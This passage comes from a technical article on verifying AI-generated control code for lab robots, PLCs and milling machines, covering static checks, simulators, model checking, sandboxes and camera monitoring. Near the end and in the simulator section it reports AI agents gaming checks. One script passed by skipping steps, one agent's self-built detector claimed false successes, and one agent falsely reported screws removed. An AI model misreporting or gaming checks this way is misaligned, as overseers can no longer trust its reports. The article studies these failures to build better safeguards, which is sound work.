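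Later results are better, though none gives a rate directly comparable to the 5.7%. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, ran ten combinations of model and software on 37 physics tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex did best. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the points agents missed, and most of the missed points came from data analysis. But these instruments were virtual and mostly replayed recorded measurements, so an unwanted approach could not break a physical tip.

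*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) presents 53 tests for an X-ray microscope at Zeiss. Systems that split the work between two agents exceeded their limits on time or number of actions more often than single agents did. Johnson and Abshire link this to the AFMBench finding that agents keep acting after the task is done. Capping the number of actions is a crude remedy, but it does end the run.

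In two runs on real hardware, Cheng and colleagues' agents, running on gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5, prepared the microscope tip without help, but their handling of faults was mixed. When the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, the agent noticed something odd but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal, and it commanded longer moves. After the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, the agent sent three commands of 2,000 steps each, which moved the tip about 6.5 nanometers in total. In a later run, claude-opus-5 was told about the jam at the start, and it moved 200 to 500 steps at a time, checking after each move. Given the same prompt, the smaller gpt-5.4-mini repeatedly commanded 1,000 to 3,000 steps.

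### Why models leave these things out

The usual explanation is that examples online and in manuals show equipment working normally, so models learn to write code for the normal case. A manual's example code for a heater typically sets a temperature, waits and switches the heater off, because it is meant to explain those commands. Lothar Wondraczek, one of the researchers behind AFMBench, similarly warns in Körner's *The autonomous microscope* that laboratory software has to do what people intend and not what is "usual".

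Mandal and colleagues' sample program for scanning has no time limit, and they instructed the agent to adapt such samples instead of writing new code. A model that followed those instructions would produce scanning code that also lacks a time limit.

Studies of ordinary software support part of the explanation. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) compared model-written code with human-written code for the same functions and found that 43.1% of the model's versions were less robust on average. Missing error handling was one pattern, but the bigger gap was in simple checks before an action, such as whether a value is valid or the program is in the right state. In an example from *Unseen Horizons* (2024), a model's version of a C program dropped the original's check for a null pointer.

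A shortage of examples can't be the only reason models leave out the checks. The human versions in these comparisons included them, and models have presumably learned from a great deal of similar code. Models may omit the checks because the request doesn't mention them, or because training rewards code that passes tests of the normal case, but both explanations are conjecture.

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs overall in models' solutions to Python programming problems than in human solutions, but such problems rarely involve a sensor that can fail or a heater that can be left on.

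An experiment could test whether models leave time limits and shutdown code out of equipment programs because the examples in manuals leave them out. Researchers could give a model the same tasks with two versions of a manual, one with ordinary examples and one with examples that include both, and count the omissions in each set of programs. Laboratories can add time limits to their sample programs before the result is known, since each addition takes a few minutes and can do little harm even if the explanation is wrong.

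## Static checks, dry runs and formal verification

There are several ways to check a new script before the machine does any real work. The fastest checks take less than a second and the slowest takes as long as the job itself, so it makes sense to start with the fast ones. A parser can find a missing bracket almost instantly, while a physical dry run might take an hour to reach the same line.

| Check | Time it takes | What a pass establishes | A fault that can still get through |
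|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing or compiling | Usually seconds | The text is a valid program | An invented function, in Python |
| Names and ranges | Seconds | Every command exists, and every written number is within its limits | Real commands in the wrong order |
| Vendor's simulator | Usually under a minute | The script runs to the end against a stand-in for the device | One pipette tip used for two samples |
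| Rule check | About a minute, once someone has written the rules | The checker found no breach of the listed rules | A mistake that no rule covers |
| Formal verification | Often seconds of computing, but hours or days of writing properties | The stated property holds for every possible input | A fault that the property doesn't mention |
| Physical dry run | As long as the job | The movements work on this machine with today's set-up | Anything that depends on the real material |

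### Parsing, names and ranges

The command `python -m py_compile script.py` checks a Python file's syntax without running it. It catches a missing bracket or bad indentation but not a call to an invented method such as `hs_mod.deactivate()`. A Structured Text compiler also rejects undeclared signals and text where the program needs a number. Even so, about one in eight of the GPT-5.5 programs that compiled in CycleBench did the wrong thing.

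The name and range checks described earlier work best on values written out in the script. A checker that only reads the code can test `pump.dispense(0.05)`, but not `pump.dispense(total / wells)`, whose argument has no value until the program runs.

Some mistakes show up only if the checker keeps track of what earlier lines did. Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert (2025), in *GLLM*, describe a system that has a language model write G-code for milling machines and then runs the result through a series of validators. The simplest one compares each command with a list of real ones, so it flags `G022`, a slip for `G02`. Another flags any line after `M30`, which ends the program. Two more follow the tool, and this short program would fail both of them if the job were drilling:

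```
G21
M03 S8000
G00 X10 Y10 Z5
G01 Z-3 F100
G00 X60
```

`G00` moves the tool at full speed and `G01` moves it at a set cutting speed. The program starts the spindle, moves the tool to 5 mm above the workpiece and slowly lowers it to 3 mm below the surface. The last line moves the tool 50 mm sideways at full speed while it is still in the material, which could easily snap the tool. One validator flags any full-speed move during cutting. The other flags any sideways move below a safe height, because a drill bit should only go up and down in the hole.

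The first of these validators uses the commands that start the spindle and the feed to infer whether the tool is cutting. It has no map of the material. Spindles normally keep turning while the tool moves quickly through the air between cuts, so a crude version of this check would flag many harmless moves. Neither validator has information about clamps.

The last validator compares the tool's path with one the user has approved. For every point on either path, it finds the nearest point on the other, and takes the largest of these gaps (the Hausdorff distance). If one corner of a 50 mm square is 5 mm out of place, the distance is 5 mm and the program fails a 1 mm tolerance. But the published algorithm compares only X and Y, so a pocket 20 mm deep instead of 2 mm would have a distance of zero. A path that visited the right points in the wrong order would also have a distance of zero, because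 the Hausdorff distance ignores order.

Abdelaal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models on six shapes, and sent each failed check back to the model for another try. When the request followed a fixed template, the models succeeded every time on most shapes. However, success meant passing these validators, so the results can't show how many programs had faults that the validators miss.

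### The vendor's simulator

Many equipment makers supply a simulator for software dry runs. Opentrons's `opentrons_simulate` executes every line against a simulated robot, so it calculates expressions such as `total / wells`. It also catches faults that depend on earlier steps, such as taking a tip from a rack that is already empty.

In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023) put this simulator in a loop that later systems still use. They asked a model for a script, ran it in the simulator and sent any error message back to the model, for up to five rounds. The task was to replace the liquid in which cells grow. Some requests listed every step, and others gave only the goal.

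| Model and request | Ran without error in the first round | Within five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, every step | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4, every step | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT-3.5, goal only | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-4, goal only | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Five of GPT-4's six failures happened because OpenAI's service was too busy to reply, so nearly every script that could be finished eventually ran. These rates are now out of date, and the strongest models in *ABC-Bench* used the same simulator on their own before submitting a script. A trial that Inagaki and colleagues mention in their discussion is still relevant. They gave the loop a longer procedure, a test of how many cells survive a treatment. The script ran without an error and counted as a success, but when they read it, they found that it avoided the errors without carrying out the steps.

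The loop makes this likely, because it ends when the error message disappears, even if the model has only deleted the faulty line. The simulator also prints a log of every step, which can expose a missing one. A script for 96 samples should take up liquid from 96 sample wells, so someone should investigate if the log shows 95.

The simulator leaves some code untested, including fault branches that run only after an abnormal reading. Opentrons scripts can also call `protocol.is_simulating()` and skip parts of the job during simulation, so those parts run for the first time on the real robot.

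### Checking a script against laboratory rules

A script can pass all of these checks and still ruin an experiment. PCR, a method of copying DNA, normally includes a control well that gets every ingredient except the DNA sample. If DNA turns up there anyway, something has contaminated the run. Here, well A2 is the control:

```python
p20.pick_up_tip()
p20.transfer(2, dna, plate["A1"], new_tip="never")
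p20.transfer(2, water, plate["A2"], new_tip="never")
p20.drop_tip()
```

The tip that has just touched the DNA goes into the control well. Every command is valid, so the simulator raises no error.

The monitoring system in *AEGIS* has two parts, and the first checks for this kind of mistake before a run. Its developers wrote 22 rules for five kinds of laboratory procedure. One requires a fresh tip between any DNA sample and the control. Others require mixing after each dilution step or forbid adding the drug being tested to an untreated well. A language model gets the rules, a short guide to the Opentrons commands and the script in a single prompt, then lists each broken rule and the affected wells.

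The developers tested this on 24 scripts. They had planted one error in each of 13, and the other 11 were supposedly correct scripts from Opentrons' official tutorials and library. But two of the tutorials, both for serial dilution (in which each well holds a weaker solution than the one before), reuse a pipette tip where the rules call for a new one. Every model flagged both. Some laboratories reuse tips in a dilution series on purpose, so whether this is a fault depends on how much carryover the experiment can tolerate. People and models copy examples like these, so if it is a fault, it can be repeated in other scripts.

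The paper's adjusted scores count the two tutorials as faulty, which leaves nine correct scripts. All five models caught all 13 planted errors, with or without the rules, so the difference between them lies in the false alarms:

| Model | False alarms on 9 correct scripts, with the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 8 |
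| GPT-4o | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 |

The best three reached an adjusted F1 of 0.97. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. Finding all 15 faults with one false alarm gives 30 ÷ 31, or about 0.97. The same answers would score about 0.90 under the original labels.

The developers also tried the rules without a language model, using a program that searches the code for fixed patterns. It missed five faults and scored 0.74. Detecting four of them required following the script's logic, for instance through a loop that relied on the default setting for changing tips.

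The models could follow the code on their own, and the rules mostly kept them from flagging code that was fine. This matters because an operator who gets false alarms on eight of nine good scripts will soon stop reading the alarms. The checks were also quick, taking about 6 seconds with GPT-4o and 57 with Nemotron, an open model on a free service.

The test has a big limitation, which the paper acknowledges by calling it a rule-coverage benchmark. Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the results show that models can apply a rule they have been given. They don't show how many mistakes the checker would miss in a procedure that nobody has written rules for. Even for the listed rules, finding all 15 faults is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 18%. Claude Opus also found all eight errors in three further scripts with two or three errors each, along with a resulting contamination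 that the developers hadn't planted separately.

### Proving that two valves never open together

A rule check still relies on a language model's judgment, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof. For PLC programs, the usual method is model checking, in which a tool examines every state the program can reach. PLCs suit this well because the stored values and new inputs fully determine what happens in each scan.

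Suppose a tank has a fill valve and a drain valve, and they must never be open together. A model writes this program:

```
IF fillButton THEN fillValve := TRUE; END_IF;
IF tankFull THEN fillValve := FALSE; END_IF;
IF drainButton AND NOT fillValve THEN drainValve := TRUE; END_IF;
IF tankEmpty THEN drainValve := FALSE; END_IF;
```

A tester opens the fill valve and presses the drain button. Nothing happens, so the program seems to work. A model checker takes the property `NOT (fillValve AND drainValve)` and considers every combination of the two stored values and four inputs, of which there are only 64. It soon finds a sequence that breaks the property:

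| Scan | Button pressed | Fill valve | Drain valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drain | Closed | Open |
| 2 | Fill | Open | Open |

The program blocks the drain valve while the tank is filling but doesn't block the fill valve while the tank is draining. Changing the first condition to `fillButton AND NOT drainValve` fixes this. A sequence like this is also good feedback for a language model because it shows exactly how the program fails.

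Some tools check only a fixed number of scans. With 10 ms scans, checking 1,000 covers the first ten seconds. A tool can cover every scan by induction, proving that the program starts with at most one valve open and that no scan can lead from such a state to one with both open. Both statements are true of the corrected program because each valve opens only if the other is closed, so the proof holds however long the machine runs. Harder programs may need k-induction, which assumes that the property held for the last *k* scans instead of just the last one.

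LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, both from 2024, connected language models to such tools. LLM4PLC returned compiler errors and failed proofs to the model so it could try again. Agents4PLC divided the work among several agents and verified the finished code, but one program that passed its checks still failed in a simulated plant.

### Current verifiers and their own mistakes

PLCverif is the most established open-source verifier for PLCs. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used it since 2019. It accepts programs in Siemens' version of Structured Text and by default checks a limited number of scans.

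Timers are the main difficulty for proofs that cover every scan. A timer can hold 32,768 values, so two timers have about a billion combinations. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a verifier that handles all of a timer's values in one formula. On programs with two timers, the verifier finished in under 0.2 seconds, while nuXmv, the checker that PLCverif can use for such proofs, took 85 to 107 seconds. With eight timers, nuXmv had not finished after two minutes.

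The same researchers later found serious faults in how their family of verifiers handles timers. A verifier first translates the program into a form it can analyze, and a translation error can make the verdict wrong. To test for such errors, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) wrote a separate, runnable definition of Ladder Diagram in *K-ESBMC*. Ladder Diagram is a PLC language that looks like a drawing of relay circuits. They confirmed that the definition's timers and counters matched those of OpenPLC, a widely used open-source PLC system, and then compared verdicts on 13 programs.

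The verifier and the new definition agreed on ten programs. The verifier skipped a timer in a stairwell light program and passed the program even though it violated its stated property. In two versions of a traffic light program, the verifier let the timers take impossible values and reported that all four phases could be on at once. OpenPLC's behavior supported the new definition in all three cases.

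This also casts doubt on the speed comparison. The verifier's fastest result, 0.014 seconds, was for finding a violation in what appears to be one of these traffic-light programs, but according to the later paper, there was no violation. A program is easier to check if its timers are allowed to behave in any way. The two papers may have tested different versions, so it is unclear how much of the speed advantage would remain.

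### A proof covers only the stated property

Even a perfect verifier proves only the properties it is given. For example, a program that never opens either valve satisfies "never open both valves". Dantas and colleagues found a real case in the traffic-light controller, which gets stuck in its north–south phase without violating any of its safety properties.

Dantas and colleagues also measured how much such properties miss. They made small changes to two programs, such as reversing a contact or dropping a condition, and 40 of the changed versions behaved differently from the originals. The safety properties supplied with the programs caught 11 of them, or about 27%. The researchers then repeated the test on 15 small programs they wrote themselves, each with a property aimed at the feature under test, and the properties caught 32 of 73 such versions, or 44%.

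These figures show that passing a proof is weak evidence that a program does its job. They don't show that verification misses most dangerous faults, because many of the changes may have been harmless and a valve that fails to open is often a nuisance rather than a hazard.

The property can also be wrong. The Structured Text example in *ESBMC-PLC+* starts motor A, waits for a timer, then stops A and starts motor B. One property forbids both motors from running together and the other forbids B from running while A is off, so together they forbid B from ever running, even though the program is meant to run B after A. The verifier correctly reported that the program breaks the second property. Dantas and colleagues describe this as a real safety defect, but it looks much more like a mistake in the specification. Their suggested repair wouldn't satisfy the second property either, since B would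 still run alone.

The stairwell program has a similar problem. Its property allows the light to be on only while the motion sensor is active or someone has switched it on by hand, but the timer is meant to keep the light on after the person has moved out of range.

If one model writes both the program and the properties used to check it, it can misread the task the same way twice, as GPT-5.5 did with the receipt signal in Kim and colleagues' tests. The best remedy is for someone who hasn't seen the code to write the properties, based on the machine's hazards and intended job. Having a different model write them probably helps, but that model may well make the same mistake if the request is ambiguous.

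It also helps to state what the machine must do as well as what it must never do. For the tank, that could mean three properties:

- The valves are never open together.
- If someone presses the fill button while the drain valve is closed and the tank isn't full, the fill valve is open by the end of the scan.
- Each valve can open at some point.

The second rules out a program that does nothing. The third tests the specification as much as the program. An equivalent statement for the motors, that B can run, would have exposed the contradiction immediately.

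Finally, planting faults, as Dantas and colleagues did for research, is a good routine test. An engineer can delete a condition from the finished program and see whether any property fails. If none does, no property protects that condition, and the engineer can decide whether it needs one.

### Collisions as a memory problem

Proofs about valves concern the program's outputs. For a milling machine the more urgent question is usually whether the tool will hit something. Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, answers it with a method that computer scientists developed for memory errors. (CNC machines are computer-controlled machine tools.)

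Separation logic is a way of proving that parts of a program don't interfere with each other's memory. Its central operator, `*`, joins two statements, and the combined statement is true only if they hold for separate areas of memory. Lee divides the machine's workspace into small cubes and treats each cube as a memory address. Each cube holds the tool, the workpiece, a fixed object such as a clamp, or nothing. If the tool and a clamp would both occupy the same cube, the combined statement is false and the program would cause a collision.

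Lee's example uses a single row of positions from 0 to 10. The workpiece occupies 4 to 6, a clamp occupies 8 and 9, and the tool starts at 0.

| Command | Positions the tool enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `G00 X3` (rapid) | 1, 2, 3 | Safe, because all are empty |
| `G01 X6` (cutting) | 4, 5, 6 | Safe, and these positions are now empty |
| `G00 X9` (rapid) | 7, 8, 9 | Collision with the clamp at 8 and 9 |

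A cutting move is allowed to pass through the workpiece but not through a clamp, and a rapid move is allowed to pass only through empty space. The proof therefore also catches rapid moves through material, which the GLLM validator checks for, but it uses the geometry rather than a heuristic based on the commands.

On rapid moves, some machines drive each axis at its own top speed, so the tool may not travel in a straight line. Lee therefore requires the entire box between the start and the end to be empty. For example, on a move from X0 Y0 to X100 Y50 with a clamp at X90 Y10, a straight path would miss the clamp by about 30 mm, but a machine with a fast X axis could hit it. The clamp is inside the box, so the proof fails. This is a sensible precaution, but on a crowded table it will reject many safe moves.

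The user also sets a safety margin, which the method adds to all sides of the tool to allow for small errors in its movement. If the margin is smaller than the machine's movement errors, the tool can still touch the clamp even when the proof succeeds.

In *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, Lee (2026) proposes connecting this prover to a language model. The prover would take the positions of the clamps and workpiece from a design file. When a proof fails, the model would get the line number, the box in which the collision occurs (for example, X 45 to 55, Y 45 to 55 and Z −10 to 0) and an instruction to go around it. This is much more useful than the word "collision" alone. However, both papers contain only worked examples. The number of cubes could also be a problem, because a workspace of 500 by 400 by 300 mm has 60 million at a resolution of 1 mm and 60 billion at 0.1 mm.

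The proof is also valid only if the design file matches the real set-up. If the operator has put the clamp 20 mm to the left of where the file shows it, the proof does not apply to the actual set-up.

### Physical dry runs

A physical dry run tests the machine's actual set-up. On a milling machine, this is usually an air cut. The operator raises the program's zero point, say by 50 mm, so that the tool traces its path above the workpiece, and runs the program at reduced speed. Like the short test moves described earlier, an air cut shows a wrong axis or unit, but it can also show a path that runs off the table.

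The 50 mm shift also hides some faults. A tool that passes 10 mm over a clamp during the air cut would hit it in the real run, so the operator has to watch for places where the tool crosses a clamp and compare the heights. An error in the tool's recorded length won't show up either, unless it is large.

For a liquid handler, the equivalent is a run with water. Weighing the plate before and after checks the total volume, because a microliter of water weighs about a milligram. If a script should put 50 microliters into each of 96 wells, the plate should gain 4.8 grams. One empty well reduces that gain by 0.05 grams, which an ordinary laboratory balance can detect. You can't tell from the weight which well is empty, or whether two wells' volumes were swapped, but food dye in the water makes both errors easier to see.

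Programs that wait for sensors need more preparation. With no workpiece to grip, the corrected gripper program described earlier reports a fault, which tests the fault branch but not the normal one. To test the normal branch, someone can insert a dummy part or force the sensor signal on. The dummy part is safer, because a forced signal left on after the test disables the check that the program relies on.

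A dry run takes as long as the job, so people are tempted to shorten the waits. A run with shortened waits is reasonable for checking positions, but it doesn't test the job's timing.

### Watching the pipette with a camera

A script that has passed every check can still fail during a real run if a tip gets blocked. The second part of *AEGIS* watches for such failures with an ordinary webcam pointed at the robot. For each well, it collects four pictures of the tip: as it takes up liquid, in transit, as it dispenses and just afterward. A statistical filter built from 26 normal examples measures how unusual the pictures are. If they look unusual, Claude Opus 4.7 examines them and decides whether to pause the robot.

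On recorded pictures, the filter alone flagged 23 of 36 planted failures (64%) and 6 of 10 normal wells (60%). At this setting it barely distinguished bad wells from good ones, although ten normal wells are too few for a firm estimate. It did best when a lot of liquid stayed in the tip, and it caught only one of six air bubbles. The paper's more favorable figure, an average precision of 0.89, measures how well the filter ranks wells across all possible settings.

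This is why the filter can't pause the robot by itself. The developers then tested the full system live, with five runs of each failure. They also tried sending every well to Claude, whatever the filter's result:

| Planted failure | Filter first, then Claude | Every well to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Too little dispensed, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Too little dispensed, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
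| Too little dispensed, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid taken up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

Sending every well to Claude would cost about $10.33 per 96-well plate, compared with $1.63 with the filter. The check helped when colored liquid was visibly left in the tip, but not when the tip had never filled, because a tip should look empty after dispensing.

Both versions failed with clear water, which is almost invisible from the side in a transparent tip. In one run with water, the system also paused by mistake on a normal well. A sharper camera would help a little, but the paper's preferred solution is a second view of the plate from above. Since many real reagents are as clear as water, the camera is probably most useful in a dry run with dye.

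When the system detected a failure, the robot stopped about 13 seconds after the faulty step. Collecting the pictures took 4 seconds and Claude's answer took 5.5 seconds. The robot then continued until it dropped the tip, which was the next point at which it could pause. That is soon enough if every well gets a new tip, but if several wells share one, the robot may move on to the next well before it pauses.

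The monitor also uses the first six wells of each run as its baseline. If a script dispenses too little into every well, the baseline will be too low and the remaining wells will probably match it. Weighing the plate after a run with water would catch that mistake.

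## Testing in a simulation sandbox

A simulation sandbox is software that stands in for the equipment, accepting the same commands and returning similar readings. It can show that an arm will hit a closed lid without breaking anything, whereas a physical dry run finds that fault by letting the arm hit the real lid. The vendor simulators described earlier are simple sandboxes, but many instruments come without one, and these simulators mostly treat every command as successful.

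### Building a stand-in

Suppose a hot plate has two commands, one that sets a temperature and one that reads it. A stand-in for it can be short:

```python
import random

class SimHeater:
    def __init__(self, fault=None):
        self.temp, self.target, self.fault = 22.0, 0.0, fault

    def set_temperature(self, target):
        self.target = target

    def read_temperature(self):
        if self.fault == "no reply":
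            raise TimeoutError("heater did not answer")
        if self.fault == "loose sensor":
            return 22.0
        return self.temp + random.gauss(0, 0.2)

    def advance(self, seconds):
        if self.temp < self.target:
            self.temp += 0.5 * seconds
        elif self.temp > 22.0:
            self.temp -= 0.1 * seconds
```

The script uses the same two commands it would use on the real hot plate. The test replaces Python's `time.sleep` with a function that calls `advance(1)` for every second of waiting, so a ten-minute wait takes almost no real time.

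The simulated plate takes 76 seconds to warm from 22 to 60 °C. If a script adds a reagent straight after `set_temperature(60)`, a temperature check at that moment will show that the plate is still cold. The readings also vary by a few tenths of a degree, as real ones do. The tester can also switch on a fault. With "no reply", the script gets an error the first time it reads the temperature, and the tester can see whether it then turns the heater off. With "loose sensor", a script that waits for 60 °C without a time limit will wait forever.

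This stand-in contains a mistake, though. The simulated heater stops at 60 °C because `advance` uses the plate's true temperature, but a real heater's firmware can only use the sensor reading. If the sensor slips off the plate, the firmware reads 22 °C and keeps heating. The stand-in can show that a script doesn't detect a loose sensor, but it makes the consequences look harmless.

A sandbox like this one can test a program's logic, including whether it sends the right commands in the right order, waits for the right signals and handles errors. A crude simulation of the equipment is enough for this. A sandbox that models physics has to predict what the equipment will do, such as how hot the plate gets or whether a gripper clears a lid. It takes far more work to build, and someone has to measure the real machine to set the model's parameters accurately.

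The stand-in above replaces the Python commands, so the test skips the driver and misses any unit conversion error in it. A stand-in that replaces the device at the far end of the cable or network tests more of the code that will control the real equipment.

### The helium microscope

The Cambridge project that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 used a logic sandbox of the second kind. Their scanning helium microscope sends a fine beam of helium atoms at a sample, moves the sample with precise motors, and measures how many atoms scatter toward a detector. The motors and the home-made detector are expensive and fragile, so the researchers didn't want to run untested code on them.

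The researchers used ChatGPT-5 mainly to plan the control software and Claude Opus 4.1 mainly to write it. The plan divided the software into four layers: hardware control, communication, scanning and a user interface. The stage, the detector and the scanning software communicate through a shared message server.

The sandbox, also written by a language model, connects to that server in place of the hardware. It accepts the same commands and publishes positions and signals in the same format, so the scanning software and the interface can run with it unchanged. The sample is a digital picture, which the simulated stage moves under the beam at a chosen speed. The signal is the picture's brightness at the point under the beam, plus random noise.

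A model could have built the same error about the microscope into both the control software and the sandbox, and testing one against the other would not have revealed it. Wang and colleagues therefore specified the physical rules themselves: how to convert between coordinate frames, which point the sample rotates around, and how far a move in depth shifts the beam's spot sideways. The models only turned these rules into code, and the researchers compared the results with their own calculations and earlier measurements.

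In one type of measurement, the sample moves in depth while the beam has to stay on the same spot, so every move in depth needs a matching sideways move. The sideways move is a good test of the software because making it 1% too long would put the beam 10 micrometers off after a millimeter of sideways travel, or four pixels in a typical image. In the sandbox, the beam stayed on one pixel over the whole range.

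Each model also reviewed the modules the other had written. They often interpreted the same request differently, which exposed errors, but many disagreements arose because the request had left something out. A person settled each disagreement by choosing the smallest change that fit the interface and passed in the sandbox, often after adding the missing detail to the request. No change to the scanning logic could run on the microscope until it had passed in the sandbox, and a person inspected every script. According to the University of Cambridge, human approval was the final step.

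Ordinary syntax checks caught most calls to nonexistent functions. Most logic and math errors in the scanning layer appeared only when the code ran in the sandbox and a person looked at the result.

On the real microscope, the software ran without faults and produced images as good as those from the older, hand-written system. Development took about three weeks, compared with many months for the old software. But Wang and colleagues don't count the errors that each stage caught, so it's unclear whether the sandbox or people carefully reading the code caught most of them.

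### A position test that never passes

The stalled scan mentioned earlier shows why a sandbox needs noise. Before recording a pixel, the software has to wait for the stage to arrive. The model wrote a loop like this:

```python
while current_position != target_position:
    pass
```

The loop runs until `current_position` exactly equals the target (assuming that another part of the program keeps updating `current_position`). If the target is 10 micrometers and the sensor's noise is about 1 nanometer, successive readings might be 10.0003, 9.9991 and 10.0012. The stage has arrived, but the reading will almost never equal the target exactly, so the scan stalls. If the simulation had left out the noise, the stage could have stopped at exactly 10 and the faulty loop would have passed the test.

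The repaired version accepts any position within 5 nanometers of the target:

```python
tolerance = 5e-9  # 5 nm
while abs(current_position - target_position) > tolerance:
    pass
```

All three readings now pass, and 5 nanometers is tiny next to the 250-nanometer resolution of the project's sharpest image.

The new loop still has two weaknesses. It has no time limit, so a jammed stage would stall it just as before. It can also end too early, because a stage that overshoots at 10 micrometers per second crosses the 10-nanometer band in a millisecond, and a reading taken in that millisecond counts as arrival. Requiring several readings in a row within the band, with a time limit, would solve both problems. A sandbox will reveal these problems only if its simulated stage can jam and overshoot.

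Wang and colleagues list three effects that their sandbox left out: hysteresis, where the stage settles in a slightly different place depending on the direction it came from; slow drift as the temperature changes; and delays in real messages. They didn't need these effects to check the logic under normal conditions. The message delays are probably the most serious omission for the software, because late messages can attach a reading to the wrong position without causing an error.

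### A simulated factory

Kim and colleagues published *PLCWorld* in October 2026 to test PLC programs in closed loop. Each scan has three steps:

1. The program takes the current sensor readings and its stored values, and calculates its outputs and new stored values.
2. The simulated plant moves forward by one scan from its last state. The change depends on the program's outputs and on the test condition, such as how slow the gripper is.
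3. The plant's new state determines the sensor readings for the next scan.

In one of the easiest tasks, a gripper has to pick up a single product. A scan lasts 10 ms, and the gripper takes between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds to close. If it takes 0.15 seconds in a test, the sensor that confirms the grip stays off for about 15 scans, regardless of the timing assumed in the program.

Half of the 100 tasks involve positioning devices, and half involve moving workpieces. Each task has several conditions, 473 in total. Four engineers reviewed the tasks, and their comments led to changes in 18. Kim and colleagues also tested the scoring rules on 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the rules caught every one under at least one condition. However, they haven't compared the simulated plant with physical equipment, and the simulation leaves out contact forces and bending. For example, a workpiece can't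 slip out of a weak grip because the simulation doesn't model grip strength.

Here are the results for GPT-5.5 without any extra checks:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 84% | 84% | 24.5% |
| Broke a safety rule, positioning tasks | 2% | 7% | 65% |
| Broke a safety rule, workpiece tasks | 0% | 2% | 32% |

The safety rules forbid actions such as issuing conflicting commands or starting a movement while an interlock condition is unmet. In hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment, so the slow gripper and lift from earlier would also have to wait for other machines. Hard tasks are also much bigger. The hard positioning tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with 9 in the easy ones, so sharing equipment may not be the only reason for the drop.

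A program can finish a job and still break a safety rule along the way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs did so in 71 of their 758 successful cases, and a test that checked only whether the job was finished would have passed all 71.

Before a program runs in the plant, a basic check tests whether it is valid Structured Text and declares the right inputs and outputs. GPT-5.5's programs passed this check in 98% of cases, but 37% of the accepted cases then failed the task or broke a safety rule. For the other five models, this share ranged from 31% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 88% (GPT-4o).

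Across all the models and workflows, 2,429 of the accepted cases didn't reach a valid finish by the deadline. When Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline, only 45 of them succeeded, so most of those programs were probably stuck rather than slow.

### Why extra checks didn't help

Kim and colleagues also adapted four published workflows that add planning, checks and repairs to a model's code. All four used GPT-5.5.

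| Workflow | Main check | Tasks that passed the check | Cases completed in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | – | 61% |
| LLM4PLC | Proofs about the program's plan | 1 of 100 | 58% |
| Agents4PLC | Proofs about the code | 11 of 100 | 53% |
| AutoPLC | Compilation | 94 of 100 | 63% |
| SemaPLC | Compilation and test runs | 89 of 100 | 55% |

None of the differences from the plain request is large enough to rule out chance. Most of the proof attempts, which use the model checking described in the previous section, reached the two-minute time limit. This happened on 63 of LLM4PLC's tasks and 69 of Agents4PLC's, and tool errors ended another 23 of LLM4PLC's. Even a successful proof in LLM4PLC applied to a model of the plan, not to the program that ran.

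The checks also led to few changes. In a separate sample of 18 tasks, LLM4PLC revised its first program on five and AutoPLC on two. Most importantly, no workflow could run its program in the simulated plant before submitting it, so none could detect that a gripper was slow.

In the Agents4PLC results, programs that satisfied all their rules completed the task at almost exactly the same rate (37 of 40) as programs for which the checker found a broken rule (49 of 53). The two groups covered different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison. But some of the rules were probably wrong or too strict, and the checker also allowed combinations of sensor readings that the plant could never produce.

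The originals might do better than these adaptations, because the adaptations had fixed budgets and Kim and colleagues had to rebuild parts of Agents4PLC from its paper.

### The same misreading in program and test

All three failures among Agents4PLC's 40 verified cases came from the program described earlier, which waited for the receipt signal X22 before releasing the workpiece. The workflow's own rules for checking the program contained the same misreading.

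The program satisfied those rules because the checker had no model of the plant and let X22 be on or off in any scan, so the gripper could open. In the simulated plant, X22 switches on only once the receiver has the workpiece, so it never switched on. This single case doesn't show how often such misreadings happen, but it does show that a simulation can catch one that a proof misses, because the people who built the plant defined what X22 means in the simulation.

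The same risk arises whenever a model judges its own work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model-written programs for physical equipment, gives several examples. In one, an agent practicing simulated robot tasks built its own detector to judge whether it had put an object in the right place, and tuned it on sixteen attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time. Each false success ended the attempt and went into the agent's memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

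The problem also occurs on real machines. In a study of a machine that takes apart electric-car batteries, the agent falsely reported success in 11 of its 13 failures on the harder task in one mode. Its inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

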